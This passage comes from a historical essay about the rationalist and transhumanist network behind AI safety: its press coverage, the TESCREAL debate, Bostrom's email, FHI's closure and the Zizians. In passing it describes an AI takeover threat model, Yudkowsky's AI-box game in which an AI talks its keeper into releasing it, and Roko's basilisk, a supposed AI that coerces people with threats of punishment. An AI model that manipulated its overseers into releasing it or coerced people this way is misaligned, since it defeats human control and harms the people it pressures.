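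The network's share therefore depends on what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple definition of the field as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They point out that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were narrower. The network's share is much larger if the term covers only the loss of control over very capable machines than under the broad definition, which also includes work on biased software.

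### The network's share today

Nobody has counted how many safety researchers came through the network, but its own institutes could directly account for only a very small share of them. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had written only on safety. FHI's staff of about 40 would have made up 0.4% of that list even if all of them had been on it.

The network has more influence on training and ideas. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities. Applications to MATS, a training programme that grew out of this world, have risen about twentyfold. Many applicants are too young to have read Overcoming Bias or attended a Singularity Summit, and may know the network's arguments only from courses and papers.

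For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how advanced AI might go wrong. Many still thought the main threat was a takeover by machines with the wrong goals, much as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued, but more of them disagreed with the standard views than McLean had expected. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field. People with direct ties to the network of the 2010s are probably now a small minority of those who publish on AI safety, though its ideas are probably still common among those who study how people might lose control of AI.

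## How the press and critics saw the network, 2009–2019

Most early coverage of the network came from the Singularity Summits, where the Singularity Institute's staff shared a stage with inventors, investors and researchers on ageing. Reporters tended to treat everyone in the hall as one movement. Splice Today's *The Future Will be Binary* (2009) called that year's New York audience a "happy band of technophiles". When Yudkowsky repeated his point that detailed stories seem more probable than they are, a writer for The New Atlantis objected that plausible and probable mean different things. The two words do differ in meaning, but the psychologists behind the finding had asked people about probability.

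A feature in Maisonneuve (2010) traced the singularity from Vinge to Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. It wrongly named Tyler Emerson, a later executive director, as the institute's co-founder instead of Brian and Sabine Atkins. The science journalist John Horgan made a more important mistake when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, believing him to be a disciple of Kurzweil. Kurzweil looked forward to merging with machines, while Yudkowsky worried that they would kill everyone. Horgan corrected himself in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, calling Yudkowsky "no one's follower".

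In 2012 the network's ideas reached a wider audience when the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck ended his book *Cowards* with a chapter on the intelligence explosion. The Less Wrong post *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers* noted that he had drawn on the Singularity Institute's staff.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a Less Wrong user called Roko posted an argument about a future superintelligence with good goals:

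1. Such an AI could save a great many lives, so each day's delay in building it costs lives.
2. It would therefore want people in the past to have done all they could to bring it about.
3. It could give them a reason by being the kind of AI that punishes anyone who knew this and held back. If they had died, it could punish exact simulations of them, who might count as the same people on Yudkowsky's theory of identity.
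4. It cannot send a threat back in time, but people today might predict that it would punish them, and act on the prediction.
5. Only people who have thought of this can respond to the threat, so only they are in danger.

Readers named the argument after the basilisk, a mythical animal whose gaze kills.

The fourth step is the weakest. It borrows from Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, in which an agent may do best by following a policy that others can foresee, even when carrying it out later brings no benefit. But nobody today can predict a superintelligence in enough detail to foresee its policy, and an AI gains nothing by threatening people who would ignore it. One can also imagine another AI that punishes everyone who did help. Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet, has the same problem, because a different god might punish believers.

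Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. He later explained that he had not thought the argument was sound, but was furious that someone had put an idea on a public website while believing it would harm readers. He also worried that another version of the argument might work. Some readers had found the argument distressing.

The ban made the argument famous, because outsiders took it as proof that Yudkowsky believed in the basilisk. RationalWiki, a website that debunks pseudoscience, described the affair at length, and *Slate* published an article about it in 2014. Musk and the musician Grimes later bonded over a joke about the basilisk, as New Statesman (2025) mentioned in a hostile review of Yudkowsky's latest book.

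Few members are known to have accepted the argument. In the 2016 diaspora survey, about 5% of those who answered called it correct. Almost a quarter thought the reasoning held but the conclusion did not apply, and the rest rejected it. A few per cent of people give absurd answers to almost any survey, so the number of real believers may have been smaller.

### A party in New York

The *New York Observer* put New York's Less Wrong group on its cover in July 2012, under the headline "Faith, Hope, and Singularity". The article connected the group with the Singularity Institute and with Peter Thiel, whose foundation had given the institute at least $1.1 million, more than four times as much as the next largest donor. The reporter, who had been to a party, wrote about members' sex lives and described Yudkowsky as "messianic".

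LessWrong members argued about the article in the thread *Article about LW Faith Hope and Singularity*. One said the reporter had talked to guests without telling them her profession. The member who started the thread said the description didn't match the groups in Toronto and Waterloo, and another said it was wrong about London and Edinburgh but close to what a tabloid would make of Berkeley. Hardly anyone disputed the facts. One commenter thought it remarkable that almost nothing in the article was false, and others complained that the mockery was in the choice of quotations.

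Readers disagreed more about Yudkowsky, who had mentioned his several relationships in the notes to his Harry Potter story. One wrote that he was the public face of a charity and that every donor he put off hurt its mission. Another liked having a leader who did not tailor everything he said to people who might be useful. A third thought the parties were a side issue and the real news was how much of the institute's money came from one billionaire.

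### *Harper's* and the "apocalyptic libertarians"

The journalist Sam Frank's *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015) grouped together Thiel, Less Wrong, MIRI, CFAR, Leverage Research and Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, who had read the Sequences. Frank visited MIRI's office in 2013 and then attended one of CFAR's long-weekend workshops, where there were about three men for every woman. A German student there wanted his parents to sign up for cryonics. He gave humanity about a 30% chance of getting through another century without an intelligence explosion, though part of him thought this was "crazy talk".

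Michael Vassar told Frank that MetaMed, his medical research company, was "not really about medicine" but about showing that reason works. Its cheapest product, a review of the medical literature, cost $25,000. Geoff Anders of Leverage had published a plan of nearly 300 steps, meant to end in an optimal world. Frank liked the workshop's friendliness and its interest in testable ideas, but found it insular. A Google scientist who had come on a whim asked him whether effective, rational people would be there at all.

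The subtitle in Harper's, "Among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley", fits Thiel better than it fits Less Wrong, where libertarians were a minority. Frank had discovered the network through Thiel's lectures on start-ups, so he saw its most libertarian side first. He told Less Wrong members online that he had not written the headlines and that a good deal had been cut in editing.

Members mostly judged the article by its effect. Some thought it was well informed but mildly harmful, because MIRI needed to persuade computer scientists and this kind of publicity might put them off. Another member replied that it was fine to look strange if one also looked influential.

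### A profile of Bostrom, and a book

In November 2015, *The New Yorker* published *The Doomsday Invention*, an article of about 12,000 words on Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015). It traced a line from the Extropians through the World Transhumanist Association to FHI, and then to Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute and DeepMind. Khatchadourian called Bostrom "arguably the leading transhumanist philosopher today". At the Royal Society in London, he noticed a band around Bostrom's ankle with the contact details of Alcor, the cryonics company. Bostrom was open about all this and reminded him, "My background is transhumanism."

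Khatchadourian also sat in on a meeting at FHI about whether a continent-wide famine could start a chain of events ending in extinction. At the Royal Society, he overheard Bostrom ask Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, why he continued research that he expected governments to misuse. Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". At the time, Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology.

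One of the profile's simplifications made Bostrom's reasoning impossible to follow. Khatchadourian imagined trillions of future digital minds and a 1% chance of such a future. He reported that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would then be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. If *N* is the number of future lives, the expected gain is

*N* × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = *N* × 10⁻²².

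For the gain to equal 10²⁰ lives, *N* has to be 10⁴². With one trillion lives, the gain is 10⁻¹⁰ of a life. Bostrom's estimates of the future population were far larger than trillions, and the argument depends on them.

Mark O'Connell's *To Be a Machine* (2017) covered the widest range of people. O'Connell, an Irish writer, met Max More at Alcor. He also met Bostrom, a researcher at MIRI, Aubrey de Grey, people who implanted electronics under their own skin, and Zoltan Istvan, who was touring America in a bus shaped like a coffin. The book presents them as connected by the wish to escape the body and death. That describes most of them but fits AI safety less well, since a person can fear a badly designed machine without minding mortality. O'Connell was a sceptic, though he liked many of the people he met. The book won the Wellcome Book Prize in 2018.

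### Religion in secular form

Nearly all this coverage drew a comparison with religion. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that people think the argument about AI "is about technology, but it is really about religion". Scholars had already developed the comparison more carefully. James Hughes had compared the singularity with millennial beliefs in 2008. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, who studies religion and science, found the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses in the work of Moravec and Kurzweil. In that pattern, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and look forward to new bodies fit to live there. The anthropologist Beth Singler later compared Roko's basilisk to Pascal's wager, with the AI in the place of God.

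Bringsjord (2011) and his co-authors argued that belief in the singularity is a kind of faith. They took their definition from the New Testament, where faith means being certain of things hoped for and not seen. But many forecasts, including a seismologist's warning of a great earthquake, are about something momentous that nobody has yet observed. The seismologist differs from the believer in having evidence, so the charge of faith succeeds only if the arguments for a singularity are bad.

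Geraci's pattern also fits some members better than others. A New Statesman review (2020) of O'Connell's next book distinguished people who plan to escape the end of the world from those who think it must come before things can improve. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted to prevent a catastrophe they thought quite likely, whereas a believer is usually sure of being saved. Kurzweil, with his date of 2045 and his hope of uploading minds, is closer to Geraci's pattern.

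Some members made the comparison with religion themselves. About twenty people from New York's Less Wrong group met in December 2011 for a winter solstice of songs, stories and litanies in honour of ancient astronomers and human progress. One person who read about such evenings reported feeling deeply "creeped out" that anyone would design a ritual on purpose. The ritual is evidence about the community's social life but has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

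### Claims to expertise, and Kruel's interviews

RationalWiki's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* captions a photograph of him as his "meat suit". The site's editors also had a more serious complaint, that he asked readers to accept things they could not check. For example, from 2002 he played an AI locked in a box and tried to persuade another person, in a typed conversation, to let it out. He won the first two games but never published what he had written. He explained that readers would see the winning argument and decide it would not have worked on them, which may be true, but the argument is little use as evidence while it stays secret.

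A member who quit LessWrong in 2015 criticised its users' habit of calculating probabilities without experiments. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* he wrote that a scientist first asks how uncertain the calculated figure is, and draws no conclusion if the uncertainty is too great. But people still have to decide whether to act on a danger they cannot test.

Alexander Kruel, a German blogger who used the name XiXiDu on Less Wrong, became the network's most persistent critic. He argued that the case for AI risk needs many separate claims to be true together. If there are five, each with an 80% chance, the chance of all five is

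0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

This is a useful check on a vivid story, but it treats the claims as independent, and splitting any forecast into enough steps makes it look improbable. Even a one-in-three chance of disaster would be alarming.

In 2011 and 2012 Kruel also sent a standard list of questions to AI researchers and other academics and posted their answers on Less Wrong. He asked when they expected machines to match people at science and engineering, how fast such a machine might improve itself, how likely badly designed AI was to cause extinction, and whether the danger got enough attention.

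The answers varied widely. Shane Legg of DeepMind, who ranked AI first among the century's risks, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher at Stanford, gave the same odds for 2050. Michael Littman, who worked on machines that learn by trial and error, thought extinction very unlikely. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, expected self-improving machines. He thought attempts to allow only provably friendly ones were doomed, because once a recipe was public, people would give their machines whatever goals they liked.

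The respondents had chosen to answer a stranger's email, so they cannot be taken to represent the profession. But the interviews showed that several established researchers who took human-level AI seriously did not share the institute's view of the danger. The interviews were also among the first attempts by anyone near the network to ask researchers what they thought. In 2014 Kruel said that the quarrel was damaging his health and that he wanted to end it. He offered to add MIRI's replies to the top of his critical posts.

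### Distraction from present harms

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in California, attacked transhumanists on his blog for more than a decade. He called them "Robot Cultists" who wanted three things that religion used to promise: superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance. He preferred to ask why people found these hopes attractive and refused to debate whether they were feasible, because he thought a technical debate would treat a faith as if it were a policy. He also thought such talk drew attention away from technologies that were already causing harm. One commenter replied that the technical debate was unavoidable, because the claims about AI had much better support than religious ones.

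Researchers who studied AI's social effects later complained more plainly that future risks were taking attention away from present harms. In 2016 Kate Crawford argued in the *New York Times* that biased software was already harming people in policing and hiring while wealthy men worried about superintelligence. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres later included this criticism in their TESCREAL thesis.

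Bostrom feared the opposite. When Khatchadourian asked him about researchers' new interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, he worried that it "would swallow up the concerns for the longer term", though he added that building bridges might be useful. Both sides assumed that attention to one problem took attention from the other. This is plausible for newspaper space but less clear for research, because money for AI safety in 2015 came largely from Musk, and nothing suggests he would otherwise have spent it on bias in software.

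### Managing an image

Members knew how they looked to outsiders, and some on Less Wrong wrote "phyg" for "cult", shifting each letter thirteen places in the alphabet, so that search engines would not connect the word with the site. Yudkowsky removed the link to the *Observer* article from the members' discussion because he thought the site should not reward trolling with a higher Google ranking. The member who had posted the link restored it with a tag so that search engines would ignore it. These measures were a little self-defeating, since readers who found out about them had a new reason to be suspicious. The ban on the basilisk had backfired in the same way.

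The institutions had more success by changing who spoke and the words they used. The Singularity Institute had dropped "singularity" from its name. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned about superintelligent AI in a British newspaper, and none of the four had come from the Extropians list. The 2015 open letter from Puerto Rico called for AI that was "robust and beneficial", and researchers could sign it without believing in an intelligence explosion. Bostrom began his talk at the Royal Society by assuring an audience of AI researchers that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity.

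The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) promoted the *New Yorker* profile on its own website, although the profile discussed cryonics and uploaded minds. Pickles called it part of a good fortnight for the institute in *Spreading the word about 'existential threat'*, on the university's site, and Conn (2015) recommended it to the Future of Life Institute's readers in *From The New Yorker*. Conn introduced Bostrom as a leading advocate for AI safety, whereas Khatchadourian's profile had introduced him as a transhumanist.

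### Did the association delay acceptance of AI risk?

Bostrom told Khatchadourian that academics had avoided the subject at least partly because "cranks" had traditionally occupied it, and they did not want to be mistaken for "flaky, crackpot" people. The best contemporary evidence of this comes from 2009, when Eric Horvitz, president of the main association of AI researchers, gathered a group at Asilomar in California to discuss the field's long-term future. The panel called for more technical work. It also hinted that the meeting was based on "a perception of urgency", which Khatchadourian attributes largely to the transhumanists, and that holding the meeting might cause unfounded alarm.

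But the researchers were also doubtful because they thought advanced AI was very far off. Bart Selman, who helped to organise the meeting, remembered the mood as "it's not going to happen". Oren Etzioni, who called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", told Khatchadourian that much of the disagreement was about timescale. The neglect also predated the network. In the 1960s, when there was no transhumanist organisation to embarrass anyone, the statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion and found it curious that people so seldom raised the point outside science fiction.

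By the Puerto Rico meeting, six years after Asilomar, researchers were much readier to listen. Bostrom's background had not changed, but neural networks had begun to improve at a pace that surprised experts. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted in an interview that machines would need at least twenty years to learn to describe the content of a picture. A month later, Google announced a program that wrote captions. Respected scientists such as Martin Rees had also begun to speak about the danger. Both changes came at about the same time, so the dates don't show how much each contributed to the shift.

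An experiment could test the effect of the transhumanist label by giving researchers the same argument about AI risk and telling half that it came from a transhumanist institute and half that it came from a computer science department. With about 390 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share who took the argument seriously. The experiment would measure current attitudes, and the effect was probably larger in 2009, when the subject was less familiar. To study that period, historians would need private records: referees' reports on papers by FHI and MIRI, reviewers' comments on grant applications, and letters from people who declined to sign or attend.

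On present evidence, the association with transhumanism probably put off some academics around 2009 but was not the main obstacle. Most academics who stayed away said the technology was too far off, and many became more willing to discuss the danger once it seemed closer. Any delay the association caused also has to be weighed against what would have happened without the transhumanists, who were among the few people willing to work on the subject when it could only hurt their careers.

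## The argument over the network's ideology and record, 2020–2026

In the 2010s most critics treated the network's transhumanism as an eccentricity. In 2023 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that it was dangerous and helped explain why companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led an AI ethics team at Google until 2020, when a dispute over a paper on language models ended her time there. Torres, a philosopher, used to work on existential risk but came to think the field's ideas were deeply harmful.

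### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism, which Ben Goertzel set out in a manifesto, is the hope that people will merge with machines and spread through the universe. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

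Torres explained the idea to general readers in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* while the academic paper was still unpublished. The paper came out in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Its argument has five main steps:

1. The seven groups share members and funders.
2. All of them descend from transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed.
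3. The prejudices of those eugenicists survive in the groups today.
4. The groups share a hope that technology will bring utopia, and a fear that it will bring the apocalypse.
5. These beliefs drive the race to build AGI.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, lists three kinds of evidence that Gebru and Torres used: the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of money and projects, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI hold none of these views. A digest of the paper by Globaia adds that many are unaware of how close they are to them. A page on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, applies the claim only to "much of" the goal of building AGI. So the thesis is about what caused the race to build AGI, and the fact that some engineers have never heard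 of cosmism does not refute it.

The fullest reply was Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan's main complaint is that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted the rest. An effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist. Brennan mostly answers Torres's own essays and says little about the history of eugenics.

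### Shared people

The claim that the same people were involved is well supported for the founders. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel all took part in the Extropians mailing list, and for years the same few people sat on several boards.

The extent of the overlap is harder to establish because Torres defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways in the Truthdig essay, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and then as anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. Of the 128 possible combinations of the seven views, 64 include at least four, but 120 include at least two. The second definition also requires only a link, which might be a donation or a friendship.

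The seven also overlap. Torres calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism "just variations of transhumanism", so someone with a single strong belief in a posthuman future can fall under four of the seven.

Less Wrong and effective altruism overlapped less among ordinary members than among founders. In the 2016 survey of readers of Less Wrong and related blogs, 39% of respondents called themselves effective altruists. That large share is good evidence of a link between the two groups, but most respondents did not claim to belong to both.

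### Ancestry in eugenics

Francis Galton founded eugenics in the nineteenth century. His followers wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave and date its decline to the 1970s. In their account, a second wave, which includes the TESCREAL groups, began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within one generation.

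The biologist Julian Huxley is their main link between the two waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

Galton also invented the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and nobody thinks that using them makes someone a eugenicist. Huxley's role shows where the word "transhumanism" came from. Max More's Extropians appeared about thirty years later and were mostly libertarians, who would oppose state control over who has children. This history therefore matters mainly if eugenic attitudes survived along with the word.

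Gebru and Torres say they did. They point to racist statements by leading figures, to support for Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and to a general preoccupation with IQ. In the Truthdig essay, Torres cites a former effective altruist's report in *Vox* that leaders had tested a system for scoring members that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom suggested that humanity might become less intelligent if clever people kept having fewer children. Torres quotes this as a eugenic worry, and it is one of Torres's best-known pieces of evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because Bostrom largely dismissed the danger. He wrote that measured IQ had been rising and that natural selection was far too slow to matter before other developments made the question moot. He did, however, count genetic selection by parents among those developments.

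Transhumanists care a great deal about intelligence, as the World Transhumanist Association's surveys and Bostrom's work with Carl Shulman on choosing among embryos show. Defenders reply that eugenicists forced some people not to have children, while transhumanists want to offer everyone a choice. But the choice might not be very free if other parents' children were all enhanced, and people who rank one another by IQ may carry old prejudices into the ranking. These are reasonable objections to enhancement, but they don't show that its supporters are racists, and nobody has measured how common racist views are in the seven groups.

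### One utopia or several

Torres compares the bundle to a religion. In this account, some atheists missed the hope that faith had given their parents and invented a heaven that people could build themselves. AGI takes the place of God, or of a demon if it goes wrong. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in doing so.

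Brennan concedes more to Torres on shared assumptions. Yudkowsky thinks AGI built with present knowledge would kill everyone, and wants research to stop indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will save so many lives that delaying it is a kind of killing. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will largely decide how it goes, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. To a medieval peasant, both parties would seem to believe in something called liberal democracy. An outsider needs to know about that common background, but it doesn't predict how either party will vote.

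Even within the network, not everyone shared the last of the four assumptions. Brian Tomasik thought that colonising space would probably cause more suffering than it prevented. David Pearce, who called his own plans "paradise engineering", thinks digital computers can never be conscious, so he would see no value in a galaxy full of uploaded minds.

The other three are closer to a forecast than to a creed. In 1998, Robin Hanson defined transhumanism solely as a forecast of radical change. By that definition, Yudkowsky and Andreessen are both transhumanists, and so is anyone who expects AI to transform the world, even if they dread it. The definition also fits Torres, who wrote that advanced technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it.

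James Hughes objected from the left in a 2023 essay with Eli Sennesh. He argued that the thesis resembled a conspiracy theory and left out socialists and social democrats who wanted the same technologies. His own surveys had found many of them in the World Transhumanist Association.

### Did these ideas cause the race to build AGI?

The best evidence for this part of the thesis comes from people who built the companies. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the history supports his claim about DeepMind, whose founders met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit.

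Defenders answer that many members oppose the race to build AGI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky thought this too weak and argued in *Time* for a worldwide halt, enforced if necessary by air strikes on rogue data centres. Torres treats these "doomers", Andreessen's "accelerationists" and the moderates between them as camps within one worldview. But then building AGI and trying to stop it both count as signs of the same ideology, and nothing a member does could count against the thesis.

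The thesis is easier to defend as a claim about effects than about aims. People who feared a badly made AGI persuaded others that AGI was possible and would be enormously powerful, and some of those others decided to build it first. Warnings could therefore help start a race that the people who gave them opposed. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared what Google might do with DeepMind.

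The importance of the ideas also changed over time. In 2010 DeepMind relied on Thiel for most of its first funding. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, any large technology company had a commercial reason to compete. Torres acknowledges that Microsoft and Google want profits, but regards the ideology as no less important. The network probably made the AI race start some years earlier, but it is a poor explanation of the race's present size.

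Gebru and Torres also cite the bundle's funding. Jaiswal reports them as saying that current and former billionaires, among them Musk, Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, had contributed tens of billions of dollars to it. The charities in this history received far less. MIRI's donors have given it over $58 million in a quarter of a century. The larger figure presumably includes pledges, investments in companies or both, and people may invest in an AI company only to make money.

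Gebru and Torres also make an argument about engineering that does not depend on the paper's claims about Julian Huxley. They argue that engineers make things safe by deciding what they are for and testing them for that use, so a machine meant to do everything cannot be properly tested. A company can test a general system for particular dangers, such as help with weapons, but no finite set of tests covers every use. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose. They also accuse companies of calling themselves safety organisations while releasing unsafe products and escaping responsibility for the results.

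### Thought experiments and real actions

Torres's strongest moral charge is about what members might do to protect the future they want. If that future is a paradise with an astronomical number of happy people, Torres asks, what would be off limits?

Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better for one person to suffer fifty years of torture than for a vast number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. If harms to different people add up, then enough specks do more harm than the torture, however small the harm of each speck. Bostrom's argument about tiny reductions in the risk of extinction has the same form.

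Brennan answers that moral philosophers often discuss repugnant cases to find out where their principles break down, and that hardly anybody acts on the results. Many effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument beyond some point. A person who thinks genocide would prevent extinction is far more likely to be mistaken than right. Brennan concedes part of what worries Torres by admitting that members find it hard to say on what principle they get off where they do, and that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they do act on some philosophical conclusions.

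The hardest case is Sam Bankman-Fried, who went into finance to give money away, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and was convicted of fraud in November 2023. Brennan notes that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud, and that every large movement has some wrongdoers. Their condemnation does not show whether the habit of weighing large benefits against rules had made the fraud easier for him to justify.

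On climate change, Brennan argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts. Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years was about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI, which makes AI a hundred times more likely to cause one. Someone who puts the AI figure at 1 in 10,000 should worry ten times more about climate change than about AI, and could be just as much a longtermist as Ord. Moral theory does matter when choosing between reducing either risk and buying malaria nets, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the whole future matters far more to someone who counts future people as much as present ones.

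Torres also objects to Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war to enforce a ban on AGI. Brennan points out that governments have weighed that risk against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres, who also wants a moratorium, has not explained how anyone would enforce it without force. Brennan ends the reply by attacking Torres's hopes for an end to economic growth and asking what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines. That is a fair question for Torres, but the answer has no bearing on where the TESCREAL groups came from or what they caused.

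### A count of safety papers in 2026

The thesis has spread into academic work on AI. In November 2026, *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro, adopted it to explain why AI safety research pays so little attention to racism against Black people. The paper also draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that Western thought takes the prosperous white man as its model of a human being. If safety researchers do the same, they will not see harm to other people as a threat to humanity.

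Silva and Oduro collected 69,344 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They set aside 54 without a usable abstract and had a language model sort the other 69,290 by subject.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harms that affect society directly | 11% | 78% |

The share of accepted papers about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share about ethics. Of 2,182 papers on safety, eight mentioned race, none made it the main subject, and none named Black communities.

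The way the papers were sorted explains some of this. The model had to put each paper in exactly one class, and the definition of ethics included research on discrimination, so a paper about racial discrimination would normally count as ethics even if its authors considered it safety research.

The neglect is also not peculiar to safety. Eight papers out of 2,182 is 0.37%. In the whole collection 254 papers focused on race, which is 0.37% as well, and 55% of those appeared at three small ethics conferences. At the seven large technical conferences the share was about

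0.45 × 254 ÷ 67,582 ≈ 0.17%.

The comparison is rough, because a paper can mention race without focusing on it. Still, machine learning researchers in general, most of whom have no tie to transhumanism, seem to write about race roughly as rarely as safety researchers do.

The companies' safety policies are better evidence of a narrow definition. Silva and Oduro found that most of them require action when a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks or escape control, but set no limit for racial discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere were exceptions. These policies reflect the priorities of people who worry about catastrophe, wherever those priorities came from.

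### Bostrom's email

In December 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, sent the Extropians mailing list a message praising blunt speech. As an example, he asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and wrote that he believed it. He added that most listeners would hear such a sentence as hatred, and used a racial slur to illustrate this.

Torres found the message in the list's archive. On 9 January 2023, before Torres had published it, Bostrom posted it on his website with an apology. He said he had heard that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He wrote that he "completely" repudiated the email, that it had not represented his views even then, and that he had apologised on the list within a day.

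Many readers thought the apology made matters worse. Bostrom blamed unequal schooling, food and health care for some differences in people's abilities. He wrote that the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his field, and that he would leave it to those who knew more. Torres complained in Truthdig that Bostrom had apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim about race and intelligence. The complaint is a little unfair, since Bostrom disowned the whole message. But he had once stated the claim as a fact, and a reader could reasonably expect him to say plainly that he had been wrong. His defenders replied that a scholar should not pretend to a view on a subject he has not studied.

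The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words as reprehensible. Oxford also condemned them and opened an investigation. In August 2023 he posted an extract from the university's letter to him, saying that the investigators did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

The email is strong evidence that racist claims could appear on the list and that someone who made one later led the network's main academic institute. It can't show how common such messages were, but somebody could count them in the public archive.

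### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, fifteen months after the apology. The Faculty of Philosophy had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, more than two years before anyone outside the old list had heard of the email. That timing fits poorly with the connection many people made between the apology and the closure.

FHI's staff wrote on the institute's website that it had faced growing "administrative headwinds" within the faculty, that the freeze began in 2020, and that in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI could not replace people who left, which would shrink any institute regardless of its reputation, and by then it was much smaller than at its height.

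In his history of FHI, Anders Sandberg described "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He put some of the blame on the institute, saying its staff liked to move fast and had not spent enough effort on university politics or making friends in the faculty. Sandberg had worked there for eighteen years and was hardly neutral, but his criticism of his own side makes the account more believable.

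The university has said very little about closing the institute. It told newspapers that it made the decision after one of its regular reviews of how it organises research, and that others at Oxford would probably continue the work, but it did not explain the freeze.

The rest is guesswork. The decision about contracts came after the email and after the collapse of FTX, so either may have left FHI with fewer supporters when it needed them. Some philosophers may never have thought its work belonged in their faculty. A department used to small grants may also have been unable to manage an institute with £13.3 million to spend. The faculty's minutes and letters from 2019 and 2020 would show which of these mattered, but they are not public.

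Bostrom left Oxford and set up a small research organisation of his own. The governance centre that had left in 2021 outlived its parent.

### The Zizian cases

The name "Zizians" comes from the blogger Ziz LaSota, who took part in rationalist events in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s. LaSota and a few friends later turned against the organisations that ran the events. In November 2019 police arrested four of the group at a protest outside a gathering of former students of CFAR, the charity that teaches reasoning. The first of the deaths for which the group became known happened three years later.

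ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), an Associated Press report, links the group to six deaths. Two of the dead were members, one killed during an attack on a landlord in California and the other in a gunfight with border agents in Vermont.

| Event | Who died | Where the case stands |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a landlord, California, November 2022 | A member of the group | Prosecutors charged two other members |
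| Shooting at a house in Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Rita and Richard Zajko | In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter, Michelle Zajko, with murder; she denies involvement |
| Killing of the same landlord, California, January 2025 | The landlord | Prosecutors charged another associate with murder |
| Gunfight after a traffic stop, Vermont, 20 January 2025 | Border agent David Maland and a member of the group | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty |

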